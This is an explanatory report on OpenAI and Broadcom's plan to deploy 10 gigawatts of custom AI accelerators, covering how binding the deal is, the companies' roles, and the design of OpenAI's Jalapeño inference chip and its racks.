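# OpenAI and Broadcom's Plan to Deploy 10 Gigawatts of Custom AI Chips

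## The October 2025 agreement and what it covers

On October 13, 2025, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced a plan to build and install 10 gigawatts of custom AI accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. Under the plan, OpenAI designs the accelerators and the systems around them, and the two companies develop and deploy them together (OpenAI, 2025). The chips come in racks, the cabinet-sized frames that hold a data center's computers, and Broadcom's equipment links them using Ethernet, a widely used open networking standard. Broadcom aimed to deploy the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029, at OpenAI's own sites and in partners' data centers. Reports in April 2026 restated this deal rather than announcing a new one. For instance, *OpenAI, Broadcom Tie Up to Build 10 GW of Custom Chips* (MIT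 Sloan Management Review Middle East, undated) gives the same 10 gigawatts and the same dates.

Ten gigawatts is roughly the power used by more than 8 million American households, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*. The companies announced the plan before they had a chip to test, so it was not yet clear whether OpenAI's chip would work or whether all 10 gigawatts would be built. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released the same day, its president, Greg Brockman, said the team expected to get its first silicon back soon. The companies unveiled the chip, named Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026.

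### What the companies had signed

In the October release, the companies cited "long-standing agreements" on co-development and supply of the chips, but only a signed term sheet for the racks.

A term sheet is a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before the parties write the full contract. They often bind themselves to a few clauses, such as confidentiality, but not to the commercial terms until they sign the contract. Either side can usually withdraw, though with some damage to its reputation. OpenAI and Broadcom did not publish their term sheet, so outsiders cannot tell whether any part of it was binding.

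There is stronger evidence that contracts for the chips existed. OpenAI's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), announced that it had advised OpenAI on agreements to co-develop and supply the accelerators, but described the rack deployment only as a target. A supply agreement does not have to require the customer to buy much. It can set out how orders work, what happens when a delivery is late and who owns the design, and leave the quantities to later purchase orders. The announcement includes no minimum order and does not tie the 10 gigawatts to the supply agreements.

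Broadcom's (2025) version of the release for investors ends with a legal caution against relying unduly on forward-looking statements, including those about the 10 gigawatts, the deployment of the racks and the timing. American listed companies attach such a paragraph to almost every announcement about the future, so it is weak evidence of any particular doubt about this plan.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave more detail on an earnings call on December 11. According to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), an analyst asked whether the OpenAI deal was a general agreement and so not binding. Tan did not say yes or no, but described the 10-gigawatt announcement as "an agreement to be aligned" on developing that capacity between 2027 and 2029. He distinguished it from the accelerator program, which he said was at a very advanced stage and would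 have "a committed element". Earlier in the call, he said he did not expect much from OpenAI in 2026.

The most natural reading is that the 10 gigawatts was a shared intention and that OpenAI had committed, or was about to commit, to buying some quantity of chips. Tan spoke in the future tense, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had already committed. Chief executives have an incentive on earnings calls to make a customer's plans sound solid, so his cautious wording is more informative than the standard language in the release.

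In September 2025, Tan told investors about a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer. The press took the customer to be OpenAI, as in IEEE Techblog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*, and this mistake still appears in articles about the deal. On the same December call, Tan named the buyer as Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that had ordered racks of Google's chips. He also reported a new $1 billion order from a fifth customer for its own custom chip, but declined to say whether that customer was OpenAI when two analysts asked. At the end of 2025, Broadcom had not named OpenAI as the customer for any order it had disclosed.

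The companies also did not give a price. Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*, cited people familiar with the matter who expected OpenAI to spend tens of billions of dollars on Broadcom's chips. Investors, who pushed Broadcom's shares up by as much as 11% that day, were betting on hundreds of billions. At prices close to those of Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, tens of billions would pay for only a small part of 10 gigawatts, so the sources and the investors probably had different purchases in mind.

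OpenAI told Bass and Ghaffary that the Broadcom deal had no investment or stock component, unlike the agreements it made with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in the same weeks. Converge Digest likened the deal to a traditional engineering and procurement arrangement. These terms meant that Broadcom had not offered, at least in October, to help pay for the hardware, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Bass and Ghaffary where the money would come from.

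Companies often announced deals that autumn before signing final contracts. Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in September, but in December Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* that it was not final. Broadcom's deal with OpenAI had at least some signed contracts when it was announced.

### Who does what

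OpenAI designs the chips. It uses its knowledge of its own models to decide what each chip should be good at, and it did the core design work on the first chip, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

Broadcom turns such a design into one that a factory can make. Long a maker of networking hardware, the company has also built a large business in custom accelerators for a handful of customers, of which Google is the best known. In its 2025 financial year, AI products brought in $20 billion of its $64 billion in revenue. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) reports that Broadcom fine-tunes a customer's design for manufacturing and supplies the parts that move data on and off the chip quickly. Fast data movement is important when tens of thousands of chips have to work together.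 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast that OpenAI would not have tried to make a competitive chip without a partner like this, because it would have been too hard. He added, with some regret, that Broadcom does the same for OpenAI's competitors.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced processors to other companies' designs, manufactures the chips, and OpenAI secured its capacity there through Broadcom. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the process for the first chip as TSMC's 3-nanometer generation. The number is a label for the generation and no longer the size of any particular part. OpenAI (2026) said when it unveiled Jalapeño that Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, contributes the circuit boards, racks and assembled systems. The October 2025 release mentions neither TSMC nor Celestica.

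The deal also does not cover the buildings or the electricity. Broadcom delivers racks to facilities that OpenAI or its cloud partners run, as Bass and Ghaffary point out. Someone else has to have those facilities ready, because even a rack delivered on time adds no usable capacity toward the 10 gigawatts until its site has power.

OpenAI had been working toward the October 2025 agreement for about two years. Data Center Dynamics dates the first rumors of an OpenAI chip to late 2023 and the first report of talks with chip designers to July 2024. OpenAI also considered raising money for a network of its own chip factories. Reuters reported that by October 2024 it had dropped that idea because of the cost and time involved, and had gathered a chip team of about 20 people. The team's leaders included Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, who had worked on Google's AI accelerator, the Tensor Processing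 Unit (TPU). Ho was still leading OpenAI's hardware program when the company unveiled Jalapeño. Altman said in October 2025 that the work with Broadcom had gone on for about 18 months, which means it began around spring 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of that year, when OpenAI was still hiring its first chip engineers. Altman said that the companies had started with the chip alone and had only recently taken on the complete rack system.

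### Accelerators, tokens and gigawatts

Most accelerators in use are GPUs (graphics processing units), general-purpose chips sold by companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Engineers first built them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once, as neural networks do. A GPU can run almost any such calculation with the right software. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is less flexible. Its designers know in advance what work it will do, so they can leave out circuits that the work does not need and use the space and power for those it does, but nobody can change the circuits after the chip is made. Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs. Tan, who has a commercial interest in custom chips, told analysts that a GPU's buyer can adapt it only through software, while the owner of a custom chip can build the adaptation into the hardware and get much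 better performance.

OpenAI's first chip is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, as happens every time someone uses ChatGPT. The model is first made by training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) until its answers improve. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about one short word, and writes its answer one token at a time.

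This puts an unusual load on the chip's memory. To produce each new token, the model has to read the weights it uses from memory again. Suppose those weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 5,000 gigabytes a second. Each reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user can get at most 50 tokens a second by this method, however fast the chip can multiply. Operators reduce the problem by handling many users' requests together, so that one reading yields a token for each of them. They also buy faster memory, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right next to the accelerator. Short, very wide connections between the two carry data quickly.

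Tan said on the podcast that a training chip needs more computing capacity and stronger networking, because training runs on large clusters. An inference chip needs more memory, and faster access to it, relative to its computing capacity. A GPU has to handle both tasks reasonably well, which OpenAI saw as an opportunity.

Tape-out is when engineers send a finished chip design to the factory. The first samples usually take months to arrive, and until then the engineers can test the design only in simulation. A serious hardware mistake can mean paying for a corrected version and waiting again. When Brockman spoke of getting silicon back, he meant these samples.

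A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant. The industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts because electricity is often the hardest thing to get, and because chips change so quickly that a count of them means little after a year or two. A company that has secured a gigawatt of power knows how much equipment it can run, whoever makes it. Altman said the first OpenAI computing cluster whose size he could remember drew 2 megawatts (0.002 gigawatts). He said OpenAI would end 2025 with slightly more than 2 gigawatts, and that its recent partnerships would take it close to 30. The Broadcom plan alone is almost five times the capacity OpenAI expected to have at the end of 2025.

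However, gigawatts measure how much electricity the chips use, not how much work they do. If one chip produces twice as many tokens as another for the same power, 10 gigawatts of the first is worth 20 gigawatts of the second to a company that sells tokens. A poor chip would likewise reduce the value of the plan. The release also does not specify whether the 10 gigawatts of accelerators counts the chips alone, the complete racks, or the cooling and other equipment that a data center needs as well.

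### Why OpenAI wanted its own chip

The main reason OpenAI gave in the release was that designing its own hardware would let it build in what it had learned from developing its models and products. On the podcast, Brockman added that OpenAI was looking for kinds of work that existing chips served badly. He also said that from about 2017 OpenAI had advised chip startups on where AI models were heading, but many did not listen, a problem OpenAI can avoid by designing its own chip.

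Bass and Ghaffary call lower cost a chief reason for the project. Altman argued that OpenAI could find large savings by optimizing the whole system together, from the transistors to the answer a ChatGPT user sees, and that this would make models faster and cheaper. Mandeep Singh, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst whom Bass and Ghaffary cite, suggested that OpenAI might be copying Google, which had made its own chips with Broadcom's technology and had lower costs than companies such as Meta. Google's experience is evidence that custom chips can save money. But Google had been making them for years, so its savings don't show what a new team's first chip will cost OpenAI, including the design and Broadcom's margin.

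OpenAI was also short of computing capacity in general. Brockman gave the example of Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares material for a user overnight. OpenAI offered it only to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan because it lacked the computing power to offer it more widely. Altman expected cheaper computing to increase demand further because, in his experience, a tenfold gain in efficiency brought twenty times the demand.

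Reporters mention OpenAI's wish to depend less on Nvidia more than any other motive, though OpenAI has said less about it than about its other motives and left it out of the release. Axios lists it beside capacity and cost. Reuters reported in 2024 that Nvidia held more than 80% of the market, and that shortages and rising prices were leading its largest customers to look for alternatives. OpenAI had reason to be tactful, since sources told Reuters that it was wary of hiring away Nvidia's engineers because it wanted to stay on good terms and get Nvidia's next chips. On the podcast, Altman praised GPUs and said OpenAI would keep needing a lot of them. Tan argued more bluntly for independence, saying that a company that makes its own chips controls its own destiny.

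Having its own chip design gives OpenAI bargaining power and a way to avoid Nvidia's prices. But OpenAI relies on Broadcom for the chip's networking and much of its engineering, and TSMC manufactures both this chip and Nvidia's GPUs. If TSMC runs short of capacity, the second design may not help at all.

The case for chips built closely around OpenAI's work also depends on how well the company can predict its future models, and Altman came close to saying so. He valued GPUs because their flexibility lets researchers try new ideas fast, and he said a more specialized system makes sense as OpenAI grows more confident about what future models will look like. OpenAI has to settle a chip's design well before the first rack goes into service, then run the chip for years to earn back the expense. If its models change in the meantime, hardware that suited the old ones could lose its advantage to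 a GPU that needs only new software. When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, it presented the chip as flexible enough for all large language models, including future ones. Such a chip is harder to build than one for the models of 2025.

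## The chip: what OpenAI disclosed about its design

A language model answers a request in two phases: prefill, when it processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the chip can use each weight it reads from memory for every token in the prompt. Memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read data from memory, limits decode, because the chip rereads the weights for each new token and does little arithmetic with them. During decode, the chip also rereads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text.

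In both phases, some processing units also sit idle while they wait for data from other cores and chips, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI wanted a single chip that would do well in both phases and spend less time waiting. Its June 2026 announcement gave almost no technical details. Two months later, Richard Ho and his colleagues Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary presented the design at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies explain their new processors.

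### The specifications

The June announcement included photographs. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* used the memory packages in one of them for scale and estimated that the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, measures about 840 square millimeters. Chipmaking machines can expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time (the reticle limit), so the die is close to the maximum size. A die this large has room for many circuits but is more likely to contain a defect. Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI designed the chip to remain usable with some faulty cores or memory channels. The photograph also showed six stacks of HBM and a separate chiplet, a smaller die in the same package, which handles input and output.

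OpenAI presented the chip's specifications at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 13.4 petaflops (PFLOPS), or 13.4 million billion operations a second, on 4-bit numbers. The chip has 216 GiB of HBM4 memory with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second, and the package is rated at 700 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and ComputerBase's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) give the same figures, but all three outlets worked from OpenAI's slides, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

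The photograph is better evidence, because Tom's Hardware counted six memory stacks in it two months before OpenAI published the specifications. Six stacks of 36 GiB make 216 GiB, or 232 billion bytes. The bandwidth is also plausible, because it requires each memory data connection to carry about 10 gigabits a second, and Shan and colleagues put Nvidia's newest chips at 9.6. Shan and colleagues also identify the OpenAI chip's manufacturing processes as two variants of TSMC's 3-nanometer generation, N3P for the compute die and N3E for the input/output chiplet.

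The 13.4 PFLOPS figure may not describe the version of the chip that OpenAI tested. Shan and colleagues give the figure for B0, a revised version that was still in the factory in August, while the laboratory tests used the first version, A0. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips in OpenAI's labs ran at 1.70 gigahertz and that the engineers planned to reach 1.80. If the published figure assumes the higher speed, the chips that OpenAI tested could do about 12.7 PFLOPS, 6% less.

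Nvidia's two relevant chip generations in 2026 were Blackwell, already in wide use, and Rubin, which had just begun shipping. For the strongest Blackwell chip, the GB300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 15 PFLOPS, 8 terabytes a second and 1,400 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin 22 terabytes a second and 50 PFLOPS for inference. However, Shan and colleagues use 17.5 PFLOPS for each of Rubin's two compute dies, or 35 in total, which matches Nvidia's figure for training. The table uses 35 because it is a dense figure, which assumes no shortcuts such as skipping zeros. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

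| | Jalapeño | Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 13.4 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory | 216 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM3e | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 15.4 | 8 | 22 |
| Rated power (W) | 700 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| PFLOPS per kilowatt | 19 | 11 | 15–19 |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt (TB/s) | 22 | 6 | 10–12 |
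| Operations per byte at balance | 870 | 1,875 | 1,590 |

Rubin is much more powerful than Jalapeño. Per watt, Jalapeño does about as much arithmetic as Rubin does at its most power-efficient setting, but has nearly twice the memory bandwidth. If Rubin's memory runs at 9.6 gigabits per connection, as Shan and colleagues believe, Rubin's bandwidth is closer to 20 terabytes a second than 22, and Jalapeño's lead per watt is slightly larger. Jalapeño also has almost four times the GB300's bandwidth per watt. OpenAI therefore devoted an unusually large share of the chip's power to reading memory, which suits decode.

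Jalapeño is slower at higher precision. At 8 bits it reaches 3.4 PFLOPS, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. The GB300's dense 8-bit figure, which doesn't rely on skipping zeros, is 5 PFLOPS, about 50% more. Tom's Hardware uses 10 PFLOPS for the GB300 in its comparison, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* shows that this is the figure with zeros skipped. Models that work well with 4-bit weights can use much more of Jalapeño's speed. The chip is poorly suited to training, which usually needs higher precision.

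### What memory bandwidth allows

The specifications can be used to work out whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed of a given task. Dividing 13.4 million billion operations per second by 15.4 trillion bytes per second gives about 870 operations per byte. If a task does fewer operations than this on each byte it reads, the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory; above that number, the speed of arithmetic is the limit. Engineers call this a roofline model because a graph of speed against operations per byte rises until it reaches a flat ceiling.

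A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it, or four operations per byte. A chip writing an answer for one user therefore uses less than 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. To reach the balance point, the chip has to apply each weight to about 218 tokens per read. A prompt of 8,000 tokens far exceeds that, so arithmetic limits prefill. In decode, the operator has to combine the requests of about 218 users to reach the balance point.

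Many current models need far more users than that. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model that OpenAI used in its tests, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks (experts), and each token passes through only 8 of them. As a result, only about 37 billion of the model's roughly 670 billion parameters are active for any one token. Each expert processes about one token in 32, so the experts would need about 7,000 simultaneous users to reach the balance point. In practice, memory bandwidth nearly always limits decode for a model like this.

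Bandwidth also sets a minimum time per token. At 4 bits, 37 billion parameters take up 18.5 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to write one token for one user:

- With one chip's bandwidth, 18.5 GB ÷ 15.4 TB/s = 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens a second.
- With eight chips, 18.5 GB ÷ 123 TB/s = 0.15 milliseconds per token, or about 6,700 tokens a second.

The first case is hypothetical, because the full model takes up about 335 gigabytes and one chip holds 232. Both cases leave out the KV cache and the scaling factors stored with 4-bit numbers, each of which adds a few percent for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

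The shortest time between tokens that OpenAI measured for this model was 1.43 milliseconds. Two chips, the fewest that can hold the model, would take 0.6 milliseconds to read the weights, so more than half of the measured time was spent on something other than reading weights. The real share was probably much larger, because Shan and colleagues describe test setups with 8 and 32 chips, which would read the weights faster.

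OpenAI made a similar calculation at Hot Chips for a full rack of 128 chips. According to ServeTheHome, bandwidth alone would allow each user 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second. The limit rises to between 5,000 and 10,000 with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system was well below either range. It attributed the gap to long paths to memory, cores competing for the same memory, and points where every unit has to wait for the others to catch up.

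Small delays add up because there are so many. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, and chips that share the work of a layer typically combine their results twice per layer, or about 120 times per token. If every exchange took 5 microseconds, the exchanges would add 0.6 milliseconds, four times as long as eight chips need to read the weights. Faster memory would not shorten these delays, so OpenAI tried to remove them from the design.

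### How the design reduces waiting

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Jalapeño does this in a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that each multiply, add and pass the result to a neighbor. TechInsights, relying on OpenAI's patents, describes the array as weight-stationary, meaning the model's weights stay in the grid while the data for different tokens flows through it. This saves the energy of moving the weights around inside the chip. The chip still has to read new weights from memory constantly, because the grid holds only a tiny part of a model at any moment.

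Google's TPU uses the same kind of array, and ComputerBase describes Jalapeño as a classic TPU internally. One difference is that Jalapeño handles smaller matrix shapes well. Suppose an array is 256 columns wide and a matrix has 320 columns. The array needs two passes and uses only 64 of its columns on the second, so it wastes more than a third of its capacity over the two passes. An array 64 columns wide would need five passes and waste nothing. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño supports smaller shapes than the TPU, Amazon's Trainium or the chips of the startup Etched, so it should waste less capacity on matrices that don't fit evenly. OpenAI has not published the array's dimensions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much less.

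The larger difference from other accelerators is in the memory. On a GPU, every core can reach all of the memory through a shared system, which is convenient for programmers, but requests travel a long way and compete with each other. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's processing cores into 64 slices, each with its own portion of HBM, Tom's Hardware reports. An even division would give each slice 3.4 GiB of memory and about 240 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. A core can read its own slice's memory with a short, predictable delay.

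This works only if the data a core needs is usually nearby. That is possible with language models because the order of their calculations is known in advance. Software can cut a matrix of weights into strips, put one strip in each slice and let each core work on its own part. It can place the KV cache in the same way. A program with hard-to-predict memory accesses would gain much less.

The cores still have to combine their results, since each has calculated only part of the answer. OpenAI built a separate network on the chip to do this, and it carries a few common patterns of exchange very quickly. A slower, more flexible network handles all other traffic, including data going to other chips. The exchanges happen at predictable times, so the software can often schedule other calculations to run during them.

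OpenAI made a design choice inside the cores that Shan and colleagues had not seen in any other accelerator. Most accelerators give each core a scratchpad, a small, fast memory that the program must fill itself. The program requests a copy from main memory, waits at a barrier until the copy is complete, and then starts to calculate. Each barrier adds a fixed delay. The delay hardly matters when a core has a lot of work to do between barriers, but with one user and a small matrix it can be longer than the calculation.

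Jalapeño's cores instead use a cache, which the hardware fills automatically when the program requests data. They also run instructions out of order, as a laptop's main processor does. If one instruction is waiting for data, the core runs later ones that already have theirs. This removes many of the barriers, so the chip should lose less speed when it serves few users.

The disadvantage is that data has to be requested before the core needs it, which is called prefetching. If memory takes 500 nanoseconds to respond, a slice running at 240 gigabytes a second could deliver 120 kilobytes in that time, so the core needs about that much data in transit at every moment to use its full bandwidth. The core stalls if requests go out too late, but data requested too early may push something useful out of the cache. TechInsights notes that copies controlled by the program are more predictable than hardware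 prefetching, which has to anticipate what the program will need.

OpenAI calls the chip a clear and predictable target for programmers, while Shan and colleagues find its prefetching harder to reason about than the usual method. Both can be right, because the programmer decides exactly where data is stored but has less control over when it arrives. To address this, OpenAI has its coding model, Codex, search for the best-performing version of each kernel, the short program that carries out one step of a model. The design therefore depends on how well AI can write kernels, and a company without a strong coding model would find Jalapeño much harder to use.

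OpenAI also reduced delays that originate outside the chip. An ordinary processor normally starts each kernel on an accelerator, and each start takes time. On Jalapeño, one large kernel can contain the whole loop that produces tokens, so the chip rarely waits for instructions.

OpenAI has published results for the system as a whole. They do not show how much of its speed comes from the memory slices, the caches or the software.

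### One kind of chip for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode have different requirements, so many operators run them on separate groups of chips, a method called disaggregation. One group reads the prompts and sends the resulting KV caches to the other, which writes the answers. The operator can then tune each group for its task, and a long prompt does not delay answers already in progress. Shan and colleagues, who were surprised that OpenAI did not use disaggregation, say that Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from it even when both groups contain the same chip. Nvidia assumes disaggregation in the DeepSeek R1 performance figures it advertises for the GB300.

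An operator can go further and buy a different chip for each phase. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists an inference chip called the Groq 3 LPU as part of the Rubin platform. It has about 80 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, five times Jalapeño's. The memory is fast because it is on the chip itself, but there is only about half a gigabyte of it, so holding all of DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits would take nearly 700 chips. They make sense as a fast addition to GPUs, which can do the prefill and hold most of the data.

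OpenAI chose to run prefill and decode on the same chips, mainly because the balance between them keeps changing. Prompt and answer lengths vary during the day, and they have changed even more as models moved from answering questions to reasoning at length and then to working as agents. Suppose an operator has 100 chips and assigns 40 to prefill and 60 to decode, which suits its traffic at first. If prefill then grows to 60% of the work, the 40 prefill chips become a bottleneck, and a third of the fleet's capacity sits idle while requests queue.

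Idle chips also use electricity, since their memory and network connections stay on. Jalapeño instead turns off the parts a phase does not need. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI found this uses less power than adding a second accelerator, which would have its own baseline power draw.

OpenAI also argues that separate groups have to move the KV cache across a network, which takes time and power. For some models the time is negligible. DeepSeek R1 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens produces less than 0.6 gigabytes. A Jalapeño chip's links to the rest of its rack could together carry that in about a millisecond, while the user waits more than a second for the full answer. The delay is longer for models with larger caches and for agents that work with very long texts. The case for sharing hardware is stronger for speculative decoding, because the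 draft model and the large model take turns every few tokens and a slow connection between them could cancel out the gain.

These arguments are strongest against buying two kinds of chip. If the chips are identical, the operator can move some from one group to the other when traffic changes, although it has to predict the change and keep some spare capacity. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed would prevent it from dividing its Jalapeño chips into such groups later. Shan and colleagues think separation can still be the better choice when demand is large, steady and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, but outsiders don't know how steady its mix of work is.

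Because OpenAI uses one chip for everything, it pays for expensive HBM4 that does little during prefill and for arithmetic circuits that do little during decode. Turning them off saves electricity but doesn't recover the cost of the hardware. The choice makes sense if electricity is scarcer than money, and it suits a plan measured in gigawatts. Shan and colleagues say that the power available in OpenAI's data centers limited the company more than its budget or floor space did.

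### Whether the chip is specialized for OpenAI's models

In its June announcement, OpenAI promised that Jalapeño would work with all large language models. Many reports described it as a chip for OpenAI's own models, and the company's statements gave them some basis for this. OpenAI also said in June that its plans for future models and products had informed the design. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote of hardware "designed for our workloads" in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

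Shan and colleagues call the chip a generalized inference chip and reject the idea that it is specialized for OpenAI's models. Peddie (2026) agrees in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, but his account draws heavily on theirs, so it adds little independent support.

The best evidence of the chip's flexibility comes from OpenAI's tests of three models that weren't in the original production plan: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's own open-weight model GPT-OSS. OpenAI had all three running at high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 was a particularly good test because it uses a method of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) for which OpenAI had no kernels of its own. A chip built tightly around OpenAI's models would have struggled with it. OpenAI says that each new family of models still needs new kernels and its own optimization.

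OpenAI's engineers also ran the video game Doom and a simulation of flowing liquid on the chip. This shows that the cores can run ordinary programs, but the chip could still be slow at everything except its main task.

All three language models are mixture-of-experts models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. The chip's advantages depend on their shared predictable memory access, large numbers of matrix multiplications and tolerance of 4-bit weights. If OpenAI's future models needed 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chip would lose three quarters of its peak speed. A model that fetched data unpredictably would gain little from the memory slices. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's lead widened in internal tests on its own most advanced models, and suggests that larger and more demanding workloads favor the design. It has not published those results,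 and a closer fit with its own models could also explain them.

Jalapeño is therefore specialized for a type of work, running large language models at low precision, and OpenAI used its experience to decide which parts of that work to prioritize. This reduces the risk that a change in OpenAI's models will make the chip obsolete. With new software, it can run new models of the current kind, but it could still be worse than a GPU for models that differ substantially from the transformer. The chip is also not a substitute for GPUs in training. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design it for that purpose, and OpenAI plans to keep deploying Nvidia's chips for both training and inference.

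### The second and third generations

Jalapeño is the first of several planned chips, and if the deployment runs to the end of 2029, later generations could supply much of the 10 gigawatts. In August 2026, OpenAI said the second was deep in development and the third was taking shape. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the second chip could reach tape-out within months. Both chips are separate from B0, a revision of Jalapeño that Shan and colleagues expect to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than A0.

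OpenAI has disclosed its aims for the second and third generations of the chip but no specifications. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, the second should improve performance per watt, and the third should make very fast responses economical. OpenAI said the way to do this was to make better use of existing memory bandwidth rather than simply adding more. The measurements of DeepSeek R1 support that plan, since reading the weights took only part of the time between tokens.

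The memory may change too. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Ho about the three generations and listed "new memory" among the topics they discussed. An OpenAI patent published in April 2026 may be another hint. It covers small bridges that connect HBM to compute chiplets beyond the current standard's limit of about 6 millimeters, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's hilarious new patent diagrams have HBM stacked up like rice cakes* (2026). Memory would no longer have to sit right beside the compute die, so a package could hold more of it.

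Mujtaba's *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI Chip With 20 HBM Stacks* describes a version with several compute chiplets and 20 HBM stacks, compared with Jalapeño's six. If its stacks matched Jalapeño's, one package would have 720 GiB of memory and about 51 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Adding so much raw bandwidth is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said at Hot Chips. Companies also patent many designs they never build, so the patent is weak evidence of what the next chips will look like.

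## The racks and the network

Even a package with 20 memory stacks couldn't hold the largest models OpenAI may have to serve, so the company has to spread each of them over many chips. The connections between those chips can then slow down the answers, even if each chip is fast. The October 2025 agreement therefore covers complete racks and their networking as well as accelerators.

### Why a large model needs many chips

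According to Tom's Hardware, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. One Jalapeño chip holds 230 gigabytes, so the weights alone need three chips. Shan and colleagues write about future models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, and the weights of the largest would fill 44 chips. They also mention context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of 2 to 4 million tokens. Even with a KV cache as compact as DeepSeek R1's, 4 million tokens take up 280 gigabytes, so a single user's context would exceed one chip's memory.

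Splitting a model also makes it faster, because each chip reads only its own share of the weights. Operators split models in two main ways. Tensor parallelism gives each chip a piece of every matrix, and the chips have to combine their results before any of them can continue. Expert parallelism places whole experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token's data only to the chips that hold the experts selected for it.

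Both methods depend on a scale-up network, with links fast enough for many accelerators to work on one model as a single machine. A slower scale-out network connects these groups of accelerators across the data center. OpenAI says it gave Jalapeño a large scale-up network so that an entire workload could stay inside one connected system.

### Two racks side by side

At Hot Chips, OpenAI presented the system as a pair of racks, one for the accelerators and one for the ordinary processors, or hosts, that manage them. Most of the public detail about their contents comes from Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited into its labs. The accelerator rack has 16 trays of 8 chips, 128 in all, and 8 trays of network switches, which direct data between chips. The host rack has 16 trays with two AMD server processors each. Each host tray sits beside the accelerator tray it manages, and eight copper cables,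 presumably one per chip, connect the two across the front of the racks. The trays are named after Asian dishes: Katsu for the hosts, Vindaloo for the accelerators and Chana for the switches.

The accelerator rack draws 130 kilowatts. The host rack has a 50-kilowatt supply but draws 31 kilowatts in production. Shan and colleagues give a total of about 160 kilowatts, which reflects actual use. A data center that reserved the full supply for the hosts would need 180 kilowatts.

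At 700 watts each, the 128 chips account for 90 of those kilowatts. The hosts, switches and other equipment bring the total to about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, 80% more than the chip's rating. The companies haven't said whether the plan's 10 gigawatts counts complete racks. If it does, OpenAI will get only a little over half as many chips as it would if the figure counted chips alone.

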